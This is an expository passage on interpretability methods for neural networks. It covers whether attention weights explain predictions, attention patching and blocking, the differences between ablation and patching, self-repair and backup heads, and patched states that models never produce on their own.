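The dispute over whether attention explains a model's answers developed in 2019. Most of the models studied were recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and update a running state. An attention layer then averaged the states, and a classifier took the average as input.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested recurrent networks that read each text in both directions. Their datasets included seven for binary classification, such as film reviews and hospital discharge summaries. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction.

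The first test used Kendall's τ to compare attention with the gradient of the output with respect to each word. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On the binary datasets, the average τ for each class was between 0.08 and 0.47. When a simple encoder that processes each word separately replaced the recurrent one, the average τ rose to between 0.65 and 0.81.

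In one test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and searched for very different attention weights that left the prediction nearly unchanged. On one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 with either. Randomly shuffling the weights on that review changed the output by a median of 0.006. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction.

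That such alternatives exist is less surprising than it looks. In these networks the prediction depends on the attention weights only through the sum

Σₜ αₜ (θ·hₜ),

where αₜ is the weight on word t, hₜ is the state there, and θ is the readout vector. The film reviews averaged 179 words. For a review of that length, 178 weights can vary freely, and the prediction stays the same as long as one equation holds. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) made a similar objection and added that the model would never produce these weights itself.

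The shuffling result is more informative, as it suggests that θ·hₜ was similar at many words of that review, so moving weight among them had little effect on the output. Recurrent encoders make this likely because each state contains information about the surrounding words. The better agreement with the simple encoder also suggests that attention was a poor guide to the words partly because the recurrent encoder had already mixed them. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) later found that, in all its models, attention correlated more strongly with the importance of the intermediate states than with that of the input words.

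In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) had run this easier test, which checks only whether attention weights correctly rank the importance of the states that the attention layer averages. They trained classifiers with five or ten classes on reviews and questions. Some of the classifiers averaged words into sentences, then sentences into a document. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the classifier again.

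Removing the item with the most attention usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in the recurrent sentence-level networks, neither removal changed the predicted class on 84% to 90% of test texts, depending on the dataset. These networks typically attended to ten or fewer sentences, so removing one could take away a substantial part of the text. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often contained enough evidence for the class, the same kind of redundancy as in attention self-repair.

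They then removed items in order of attention until the predicted class changed, and repeated this in order of the gradient with respect to each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 networks with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals on more than half of the texts. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. Their results support this moderate claim well, since the attention order beat a random order in many cases.

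Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. In a real network, one set of parameters has to produce the weights for every text, which rules out many of the patterns that a separate search for each text can find. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four other tests:

- They replaced attention with fixed uniform weights, to find datasets on which the classifier needed attention in the first place.
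- They retrained with different random seeds, to measure how much attention varies without any adversary.
- They gave the weights to a simple network that processes words separately, to see whether the weights were useful outside the original model.
- They trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible.

*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey, notes that these experiments covered six binary datasets and that training the adversarial model proved difficult, with results that varied by task. Its training loss added up, over all texts,

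TVD(ŷₐ, ŷᵦ) − λ KL(αₐ, αᵦ),

where TVD measures the difference between the two models' predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets the balance. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), the adversarial model did find alternative patterns, but they were closer to the originals than those of Jain and Wallace. They were also less useful to the simple network. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training on question answering and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and it failed to produce different patterns there.

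For several datasets, the adversarial models support the claim that a task can be solved with many attention patterns. It is much less certain that a particular trained network would work equally well with another pattern. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, accuracy dropped sharply when the experimenters kept a trained model's parameters and optimized its attention to diverge from the original. Training a new model with divergent attention avoided that drop. The rest of a network evidently adapts to the attention pattern it is trained with.

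*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces the shift from visualizing attention to intervening on heads back to this debate. The numbers from the 2019 classifiers don't carry over to transformers. Those models had one or two attention layers, and the last one fed the classifier directly. A transformer has several heads per layer and a residual stream that bypasses them, so attention and effect can diverge in more ways.

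### Uniform attention and balanced brackets

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines the first claim in transformers, on a task simple enough for proofs. The networks read a string of brackets of several types and predict the next bracket. A closing bracket has to match the last opening bracket that is still unmatched, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. An easily readable solution would attend only to that last unmatched opening bracket.

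They studied two-layer networks whose first layer outputs only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Under mild conditions, such a network can be optimal on strings of every length only if matched pairs cancel in the second attention layer:

A_open v_open + A_close v_close = 0,

apart from a component that the normalization step removes. The proof inserts more and more matched pairs into a string, which must not change the bracket that closes it. If each pair left a remainder, the remainders would add up and normalization would shrink everything else. In the end the output would depend on the inserted pairs and no longer on the unmatched bracket.

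This balance condition restricts the products of weights and values, so many different weights can satisfy it. If an opening bracket receives twice the weight of its partner, its value vector must be half as long as its partner's and point in the opposite direction. The ratio between the two weights must be the same for every closing bracket that attends to them, but it can be any positive number, including 1.

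Uniform attention therefore works. Take the string "[()" and let the values be p for "[", q for "(" and −q for ")". The uniform average is (p + q − q)/3 = p/3, which contains only the unmatched bracket's value, so the next closing bracket must be "]". If several brackets are unmatched, all their values remain in the average, and the MLP layer can identify the innermost one because the values also depend on depth. The network also needs a start marker, because otherwise a string and that string written twice would have the same average. Here, every string of a given length has the same attention pattern, and all the information about the brackets is in the values.

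Wen and colleagues also trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and up to four levels of nesting. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training, but most of their attention patterns did not single out the last unmatched bracket. On one test string, the average squared distance between the patterns of networks from 40 random initializations was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. Networks with fixed, uniform attention reached over 99% accuracy.

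The variation depended on the rest of the network. Replacing the first layer with a simple fixed code for type and depth reduced the distance between initializations to 0.24. The experiments compared separately trained networks and did not exchange patterns within a single network. They therefore show that the task doesn't determine the pattern, but not that any of these networks could perform the task without its own pattern.

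### Separating the pattern from the values

A head's output depends on its attention weights and its values, and an experimenter can patch either one alone. To patch only the pattern, the experimenter saves the attention weights from the clean run and uses them in the corrupted run with the corrupted run's values. To patch only the values, the experimenter inserts the clean run's values and keeps the corrupted run's attention weights.

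The toy classifier has had a fixed attention pattern until now, so illustrating this requires a different corrupted input. The clean input still has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 1, 2 and 4. The new corrupted input has weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 4.

| Weights | Values | Head output | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 1.0 | −3 | 0 |
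| Clean | Corrupted | 1.3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 1.2 | −1 | 0.33 |
| Clean | Clean | 1.6 | +3 | 1 |

The separate recoveries add up to 0.83. The remaining 0.17 comes from position 2, where the clean run has both a higher weight and a higher value. The product of these two differences appears only when both the pattern and the values are patched, so there is no unique way to assign it to either.

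Blocking is the third kind of test. The experimenter prevents one position from attending to another in chosen heads or layers, usually by setting the score to minus infinity before the softmax. Unlike patching, this removes a connection whether or not the two inputs differ there, so it can detect the role of a value that is the same in both. The softmax then redistributes the blocked weight among the remaining positions. Blocking position 1 on the toy classifier's clean input changes the other weights from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25, which raises the head's output from 1.6 to 2.5 and the logit difference from +3 to +12. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax, without rescaling, lowers the output to 1.0 and the logit difference to −3. Position 1 looks harmful in the first version and indispensable in the second, so a report of a blocking experiment needs to specify which version it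 used.

### Blocking and patching in recent models

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) used these methods in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* to trace how the word "not" changes a language model's answer to questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". They patched only the part of an attention output that came from chosen words, and measured how much of the difference between the plain and negated questions each route accounted for. In a model with 12 billion parameters, the direct route from the negation to the final position accounted for at most 1.3%. The route from the negation to words such as "the capital of" reached 15.1% in early layers, and the route from those words to the final position reached 21.9% in later ones. The effect of negation evidently travels along an indirect path that attention from the final position would not reveal. But each figure comes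 from a separate experiment, so they don't prove that the same information travels along both steps.

Words such as "Spain", which identify the original answer, also had a large effect on the final position. Yoon and colleagues patched attention weights and values separately and found that this effect came mainly from changes in attention. Yet a large change in one head's attention had little effect by itself. On factual questions where the model successfully changed its answer, negation cut one head's attention to these words from 36.3% to 8.6%. Restoring that head's original contribution from these words closed only 0.8% of the gap between the two questions, while restoring the full outputs of five heads closed 21.4%.

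Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied a model closer to a small classifier with a CLS position, although it has 421 million parameters. It chooses between answer options, each with a name and a description, and scores each option at a marker placed before it. To test whether the model relied on the names or the descriptions, the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions. Their fine-tuned version then followed the misplaced name on 66.9% of 320 questions. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in four of the 28 layers cut this to 16.2%. With the names in their original places, the same block lowered accuracy only from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options changed the 66.9% figure by less than six percentage points.

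One of these control experiments shows attention without a direct effect. Up to a third of the markers' attention went to the text, but blocking those connections in all 28 layers left accuracy at 90.3%. The correct option depends on the text, so information about the text must have reached the markers through other positions or through two further attention layers after the encoder.

Khan and colleagues found that, across 13 windows of four layers, the markers' attention to names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking it. The windows overlap, so there are fewer than 13 independent data points. Across all 448 heads, the correlation between a head's attention to names and the effect of removing that head was 0.01. This second comparison changes the intervention as well as the scale, because removing a head also removes whatever it collects from other positions. Blocking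 the name connections one head at a time would be a fairer test.

Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, ran that type of test on a 14-billion-parameter language model that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital records. When the model reached the character that separates a code from a similar one named earlier in its reasoning, one head gave a third of its attention to the earlier mentions of the similar code, compared with 2% for random heads. Blocking that attention removed the head's entire effect on the choice. Another head attended to the relevant part of the code list, and blocking that attention removed 70% of its effect. Blocking attention to comparable text elsewhere removed none of either head's effect, so the attention patterns correctly showed where these heads got the information they used.

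The attention pattern did not show what information the heads took from the earlier mention of the similar code. Saha Roy replaced that mention with either filler text or an unrelated code. Both replacements weakened the model's preference, with no detectable difference between them. The heads might use the identity of the similar code, or they might depend only on the reasoning text being intact.

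### A case of agreement in small transformers

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, found that attention patterns closely agreed with activation patching results in 45 networks. Each network has two layers, one head per layer and 4,051 parameters. The networks read groups of three symbols in random order and predict the next symbol. In each group, one symbol stands for a cause and the other two for its effects.

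In every network, one attention layer concentrated its weight on a few positions and the other spread it widely. The concentrated layer was the first in 31 networks and the second in 14. The researchers took two sequences whose current groups differed only in the latest symbol and patched one layer's attention output, copying it from one run to the other. Patching the concentrated layer recovered a large part of the difference in the model's output, whether that layer was first or second. Patching the spread-out layer recovered almost nothing, and patching both worked no better than patching the concentrated layer alone. The symbol's own vector, which reaches later layers through the residual stream without attention, recovered 0.469 by itself.

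The task probably explains much of this agreement. Only the current group of three is relevant to the next symbol, while a training sequence is about 240 symbols long. Late in such a sequence, a nearly uniform pattern gives each symbol a weight of less than 1%, so changing one symbol hardly changes the head's output. In Wen and colleagues' bracket task, the whole string is relevant, and a completely uniform pattern can supply everything the network needs. The agreement also concerns which *layer* matters. Within the concentrated layer, the weights depend only on position, so the evidence about the cause comes entirely from the values.

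## Redundancy and interaction: why patching and removal disagree

In the toy classifier, patching position 1 does nothing, because the effect of patching depends on how much a value differs between two inputs, and this value is the same on both. Setting the position to zero still flips the class, because the effect of ablation depends on the size of the value on a single input.

### Contrast and level

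Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, states this as two identities. Suppose component i adds αᵢ(x) times a fixed vector to the residual stream on input x, and βᵢ is the effect of one unit of that vector on Δ. If every other component keeps its output, then on an input B

- patching component i from input A changes Δ by βᵢ (αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B)),
- setting component i to zero changes Δ by −βᵢ αᵢ(B).

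Patching measures the difference between a component's contributions on two inputs, while ablation measures its contribution on one input, and neither quantity limits the other. Khemais proves this by constructing a case in which patching any one component flips the decision but ablating any one does not. In the smallest version, two components each contribute +1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, so Δ is +2 on A and −1 on B. Patching either component from A into B raises Δ to +0.5 and flips the class. Setting either one to zero on B raises Δ only to −0.5, which leaves the class unchanged. An experimenter would call each component decisive after patching alone, but dispensable after ablation alone. The two methods disagree here even though neither component compensates for the other, since their contributions just add.

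This case doesn't explain recovery scores above 1, although Khemais also presents it as an explanation for them. Each patch in the example closes half the gap, and with n such components, each would close 1/n of it. When contributions add, a component can recover more than the whole gap only if something else in the network contributes in the opposite direction.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put patching and ablation on a single scale. If a component has the value a on the clean input and a′ on the corrupted one, replacing it with v amounts to a dose of

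λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′).

The clean value has λ = 1, the corrupted value has λ = −1, and the midpoint has λ = 0. For the toy classifier this gives:

| Position (weight) | Clean and corrupted value | Drop in head output, noising | Drop in head output, zero ablation | Dose λ of zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.6) | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.6 | undefined |
| 2 (0.3) | 2, 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −3 |
| 3 (0.1) | 4, −6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

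Zero ablation moves the activation at position 3 less than halfway to its corrupted value, but moves the one at position 2 twice the distance to its corrupted value. Ranking positions by zero ablation therefore compares interventions whose relative sizes the experimenter did not choose. Mean ablation has a similar problem. It may land near λ = 0 on average, but when a pair has a small contrast, the intervention can be very large relative to that contrast.

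### When other components respond

Khemais's identities hold only if every other component keeps its output. In the toy classifier, the head's readout weight is zero, so both identities predict that removing the head has no effect, but removing it changes Δ by 6 because it changes the neuron's output. For a head and the MLP that follows it in the same layer, Khemais shows that this error equals the change in the MLP's output when the head's contribution is removed from the MLP's input. If that layer feeds the readout directly, ablating only the MLP produces no error.

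To test the theory, Khemais trained small transformers with four layers of four heads each. Each input listed three pairs of symbols, then a marker and one more symbol. The marker determined whether the network had to look up that symbol's partner directly or first translate the symbol with a fixed code and look up the partner of the result.

In one network, patching the first MLP layer between the two formats gave a median recovery of 1.043 and flipped the answer in 85% of cases. Ablating the same layer left 57% of the answers in the receiving format correct. Almost all the errors were the answers the network would give if it looked up the disguised key without translating it, so the ablation had removed the translation step but not the lookup.

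Khemais ablated by editing weights. Overwriting a single component's output during the run gave the same Δ to within 0.00001 logits, as long as the replacement value was the same, so weight editing doesn't explain the difference between ablation and patching.

In five other networks, Khemais ablated every non-empty subset of the components that patching had identified, 39 subsets in all. For each subset, Khemais measured the largest gap between the Δ that the additive theory predicted and the actual Δ. The larger this gap, the less often the theory predicted the network's answer, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 subsets had also suggested that the theory works when the gap is below about 6.8 logits and fails when it is above about 10. Khemais applied this rule unchanged to all 39 subsets and withdrew it after it failed on nine, six of which were not among the first 14. On a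 second task the correlation was −0.90, but that test used 15 subsets of components from one network.

Testing nested subsets also showed that removing a second component can reverse an error. In one network, removing a single head made the model translate keys that needed no translation, on 93% of inputs in that format. When Khemais also removed the MLP in the same layer, the model instead made the opposite error, taking disguised keys literally on 97.7% of inputs in the other format. Tests of single components could not have predicted this reversal.

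Interactions in these networks also extend across layers. In the companion paper *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), Khemais split the error for 18 subsets that spanned several layers. Interactions between layers contributed a median of 0.59 logits, about twice the median total error of 0.30, because they often cancelled the contribution from within layers. The paper also examined a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on five pairs of sentences about two people. For one pair, patching six components together recovered the full gap. Setting the same six to zero on both sentences still left 76% of the difference between them, so the model did not need these components for most of it, even though they could carry the answer.

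### The interaction between a component and the rest

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a general account of why noising and denoising a component can have different effects. In a patching experiment, the component can have its clean or its corrupted value, and the rest of the network can run on the clean or the corrupted input. Write Y(rest, component) for the output in each of the four combinations, with c for clean and k for corrupted. Then

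noising effect = Y(c, c) − Y(c, k),

denoising effect = Y(k, c) − Y(k, k),

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect.

Causal mediation analysis calls the first the natural indirect effect and the second the pure indirect effect. Both measure the effect of the same change in the component, but against different backgrounds, and the interaction measures how much that effect depends on the background.

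At position 2 of the toy classifier, noising has an effect of 3 and denoising has an effect of 0, so the interaction is 3. At position 3, the effects are 6 and 3, so the interaction is also 3. The two interactions must be equal because the inputs differ only at positions 2 and 3, so when one is patched, the other is the only part of the background that differs between noising and denoising. Position 1 has an interaction of 0 because both inputs have the same value there, and neither a patch nor an interaction can reveal dependence on a shared value.

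The sign of the interaction depends on how the components combine. In the table below, A and B are both on in the clean run, where Δ is +3, and both off in the corrupted run, where Δ is −3. The last column gives the effect of noising both together minus the sum of the effects of noising each alone.

| How A and B combine | Noising A | Denoising A | Interaction of A with the rest | Joint effect minus sum |
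|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 6 | 0 | +6 | −6 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 6 | −6 | +6 |

The last two columns have opposite signs because they describe the same dependence from opposite starting points. If both components are necessary, A has a larger effect when B is clean than when B is already corrupted.

The interaction is zero if either the component or everything that bypasses it has the same value on both inputs. It is also zero if the later network combines the changes in the component and in what bypasses it by addition. The toy classifier would meet this second condition if its neuron had a threshold of 0 instead of 1. The head's output in the four runs is 1.6, 1.3, 0.6 and 0.3, so the neuron would be active in all four, and position 2 would have the same effect in both directions.

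For a smooth network, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

interaction = δᵀ H δ′,

where δ is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, δ′ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the later network. The product explains why the interaction tends to grow with the distance between the inputs: both changes get larger. If an experimenter moves only the component gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the interaction should grow roughly in proportion, and it did for the six GPT-2 heads in the paper's test. In most transformers compiled from a program, by contrast, the interaction is close to zero.

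### Interaction in GPT-2

When the interaction is large, noising and denoising can rank the same components very differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. On a grammar task where the two inputs differ in whether one word is singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On the task with John and Mary, it was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the names and 0.509 when it contained random new names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with random names was only 0.15.

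The paper attributes the high correlations to the similarity of the inputs, but symmetry could also produce them. Reversing the roles of the clean and corrupted inputs exchanges the noising and denoising effects and changes the sign of the interaction. If both sentences of a pair are equally likely to be the clean one, the two effects have the same average, however large the interaction is on each pair. Pairs made by swapping names nearly meet this condition, but pairs made with random names don't. The interactions would also cancel in a two-class classifier if an experimenter averaged over pairs in both directions. To detect an interaction, the experimenter would have to keep the clean class fixed or look at individual pairs.

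With random names, one head that copies the correct name to the output had the largest denoising effect, 2.575, but ranked only twelfth by noising effect, at 0.294. The difference is its interaction, −2.281. Restoring this head alone on a corrupted sentence supplies much of the answer, which the noising ranking doesn't show. The denoising ranking, in turn, doesn't show that other components largely make up for the head's loss on a clean sentence.

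Earlier heads that detect the repeated name had the opposite pattern. One had a denoising effect of 0.020 but a noising effect of 1.082, the second largest. Restoring its output has little effect when the input contains no repeated name for the other heads to use. The known circuit for this task has 26 heads. Noising ranked all nine heads of this kind in its top 26, while denoising ranked only one that high.

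Groups of heads interact too. Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with corrupted values lowered Δ by 4.75 on average, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger intervention did less damage on 860 of 1,000 sentence pairs. This is because the other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but harm it when the circuit is corrupted. Corrupting them lowered Δ by 1.44 in the first case and raised it by 1.08 in the second, so their clean outputs had been pushing the damaged model towards the wrong name.

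### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate a component's contribution because later components change their outputs in a way that offsets the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* defines this self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect.

In the erasure example from logit attribution, component B cancelled A's contribution of +4. Removing A changes its direct effect by −4 but leaves Δ at +1, so the self-repair is 0 − (−4) = 4.

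The 2024 study removed single heads from several language models while they processed ordinary text. On average, the rest of the model partly compensated for the loss of many later-layer heads, but the amount varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Some of the compensation came from LayerNorm. Removing a head often reduces the norm of the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and enlarges all remaining contributions. This offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, a rough figure because the researchers had to cap extreme ratios. Small groups of neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output also contributed, because they have less to cancel once the head is removed.

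Attention heads can also compensate for removed components. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a GPT-2 head that lowers a word's score when the word has appeared in the text and earlier components already predict it. After they ablated the three main name-copying heads, this head and a similar one suppressed the correct name less, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Other heads, called backups, contributed little in the normal run but began to copy the name after the ablation.

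Is such a response a switch that the ablation turns on, or a constant dependence that the ablation reveals? Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. They first identified one or two neurons per model that carried about half of the effect on the verdict. Then they moved these neurons step by step from their values on one statement to their values on its opposite, and measured how much a later unit r supported the correct verdict at each dose λ. A switch would produce a flat response followed by a rise. They instead found an approximately straight line,

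E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the average support that does not depend on the dosed neurons, and γ is how strongly support depends on them. Of 81 later units, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. In 52 of those, γ was negative, so their support rose as the original signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted support at two intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

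The formula also suggests how a unit could look like a dormant backup without any switch. With own = 2 and γ = −2, the unit contributes 0 in the clean run because its own evidence and its opposition to the dosed neurons happen to cancel. It contributes 2 when the dosed neurons are at their midpoint and 4 when they have the opposite value.

The results support a gradual response over the range of natural values, but they don't establish a single cause for all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose output weights favoured words for truth or falsehood, so 68 of 81 is not an estimate of how common such dependence is. In GPT-2, only seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law. Any smooth network would also show a nearly straight line over a small enough change.

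### Backups that single tests cannot find

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that some backups are invisible as long as the rest of the network is intact. Their example has the form

Δ = q + (1 − q)b,

where q is 1 if the main component is present and 0 if it is absent, and b is the backup's activation, normally 1. With q = 1, changing b has no effect, and the gradient with respect to b is zero. An irrelevant component with the same activation gives exactly the same measurements. Once the main component is gone, removing b lowers Δ from 1 to 0, while removing the irrelevant component still does nothing. No score based on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact network can tell the two apart.

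One way to find backup components is to measure each candidate's ablation effect with the main components present and again with them removed, then rank the candidates by how much the size of the effect grows. In GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task, removing the three main name-copying heads lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups too lowered the logit difference by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

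The growth score separated the eight backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665, and measuring effects only after the removal reached 0.758. As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, which damaged the model by a similar amount. The AUC then fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage.

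A second experiment tested whether the eight top-ranked candidate heads carry out the repair. The researchers removed the main heads but froze the candidates at their normal outputs, so they could not respond to the removal. Freezing them reduced the logit difference by another 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, although the random result varied widely.

The evidence is weaker beyond this well-studied circuit. Across twelve cases from four types of mechanism, the growth score had a mean rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair measured by freezing. The method also requires the experimenter to know the main components in advance.

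Even for the known backups, the result depends on the measure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the four that most resemble the main name-copying heads and found that three had almost the same effect on Δ whether or not the main heads were corrupted. The effect of a different backup grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and another switched from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the difference between two names' scores, whereas Gong and colleagues measured changes to the whole output distribution. The list of eight also comes from an earlier ablation study that chose heads by a threshold, so it is not an independent record of what each head does.

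### Combined tests and their cost

To test two components for redundancy, an experimenter can corrupt A, B and then both in the clean run. The interaction between them is

I(A, B) = effect of both − effect of A − effect of B.

A positive value means that each component matters more once the other is removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this for two early MLP layers in GPT-2 on a task about comparing years. Ablating one lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the other lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The separate drops add up to 0.891, so ablating one layer at a time missed 0.216 of the joint effect.

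A positive interaction doesn't always indicate a backup. In the erasure example, removing A has no effect, removing B raises Δ by 4, and removing both has no effect, so the interaction is +4 even though B cancels A rather than providing a second source of the answer. The individual effects distinguish the two cases. Removing B changes Δ by 4 while A is present and by 0 once A is gone, whereas a backup becomes important only after the component it backs up is removed. The growth score would therefore rank B low, so it can find backups but not suppressors whose effect disappears when the component they cancel is removed.

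Freezing later components is another way to find what offsets an ablation. With A removed and B frozen at −4, Δ falls to −3. Letting B recompute brings Δ back to +1, so B accounts for the entire repair. In a small classifier, the experimenter can remove a head, freeze everything after it, and then let the later components recompute one at a time or in groups.

With three or more components, pairs may not explain everything. The interaction specific to A, B and C is

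I(A, B, C) = E(ABC) − E(AB) − E(AC) − E(BC) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C),

where E is the effect of corrupting the named components together. Zeroing the toy classifier's three positions shows why such terms matter. The separate effects are 6, 6 and 4, while any two or all three together have an effect of 6. The pairwise interactions are −6, −4 and −4, so the single effects and pairs add up to 2. The three-way interaction of +4 makes up the difference.

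Testing every combination of components is impractical for most networks because the number of combinations doubles with each added component. GPT-2 small already has 10,296 pairs of heads. The method of Gong and colleagues avoids this growth by testing only how each candidate interacts with the removed set as a whole. It needs two runs per candidate and two shared runs, or 284 runs for the 141 heads left after removing three. Scoring GPT-2 small on 48 prompts took about six seconds on one graphics processor, and a model with 8 billion parameters took six minutes. The result combines all interactions between a candidate and the removed set, so it doesn't show which member of the set is responsible.

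In a small classifier, it is possible to test every combination of large components. Konda's elliptic-curve network has eight heads and two MLP layers, which give 1,024 combinations. Testing all of them on 200 pairs of curves would take 204,800 runs and would give every interaction among the ten components exactly, for the chosen pairs and replacement values. Testing every combination of smaller units is impossible, since the 128 input positions already form 8,128 pairs and the 512 neurons of one layer form 130,816.

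Bouger and colleagues removed the six heads with the strongest contributions from their 12-layer prompt classifier. The F1 score barely fell, and they suspected that other heads had compensated. A conditional scan could test this by measuring each remaining head's effect with and without those six. If no effect grew and freezing the later components made no difference, the six heads were probably unimportant to the classification, despite what logit attribution had suggested.

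### Interaction as information

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against using denoising to correct a ranking for interaction, although they describe it as the effect through the component alone. They object because the corrected ranking would discard most of the heads that detect the repeated name, which the model needs on clean sentences. They consider the interaction a fact about the mechanism and recommend reporting it alongside the two effects. They compare it to a medical study in which alcohol appeared to increase the risk of a stomach infection in younger people and reduce it in older ones. Reporting only the average effect would hide this difference, which was the main result.

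Their argument is convincing, but a single head's interaction with the rest of the network is hard to interpret. In GPT-2, the heads that detect the repeated name have positive interactions, and so do two heads that work against the correct answer. Only pairwise tests distinguished the two groups. When the researchers corrupted the heads that use information about the repeated name, the detecting heads helped less and the opposing heads did less harm. A head can also have a small overall interaction but a large one with a specific part of the network. The backup whose effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 had an interaction of only −0.07 with the network as a whole.

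The researchers could connect these numbers to the components' roles because earlier work had already described the circuit. In an unfamiliar classifier, a negative interaction might come from a second copy of a signal, a suppressor, the final LayerNorm or a saturated neuron. In a network with eight heads, testing all 28 pairs of heads and freezing the later components would rule out many of these explanations.

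## Patched states the model never produces by itself

A patch inserts values from one run into another, which can create a combination of values that no input produces. In an unpatched run of the toy classifier, the neuron's activation is h = max(0, o − 1), where o is the head's output. Copying the clean neuron value into the corrupted run gives o = 0.3 and h = 0.6, but without a patch, o = 0.3 always gives h = 0.

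The mismatch doesn't affect the logit difference Δ here, because the readout weight on o is zero. Δ is +3, as for any input with h = 0.6. But suppose the head's output is never negative on the data, and a later neuron computes max(0, h − o) with a readout weight of −20. This neuron outputs zero on every natural input, because h never exceeds o. In the patched run it outputs 0.3 and lowers Δ by 6, to −3. The recovery score falls from 1 to 0 because of a neuron that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour.

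Whether a patch creates a state the model never produces by itself depends on how much is copied. Copying the whole residual stream at every position reproduces the other run from that point on. Copying it at one position puts a vector the model does produce beside vectors from a different input. Copying a single neuron or direction can give even the patched component a value the model never produces.

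### How patches leave the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that patching single coordinates almost always produces some unnatural states. In their simplest case, natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside. All such mixtures are natural only if every combination of the coordinates' individual values is natural. Konda's elliptic-curve inputs, where some values are products of others, don't meet this condition.

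The researchers also measured divergence in language models, for three methods:

- adding the difference between the average activations of two conditions,
- replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features,
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find directions whose patches change the output as a hypothesis predicts.

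The main measure was the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a second natural sample was.

A patched state can be far from any natural state without misleading the experimenter. Grant and colleagues call a change v harmless if it doesn't affect the result of the later computation ψ, so that ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every natural state x. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a route that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output. Whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being tested, because a change that doesn't affect the final output can still mislead an experimenter about an intermediate layer.

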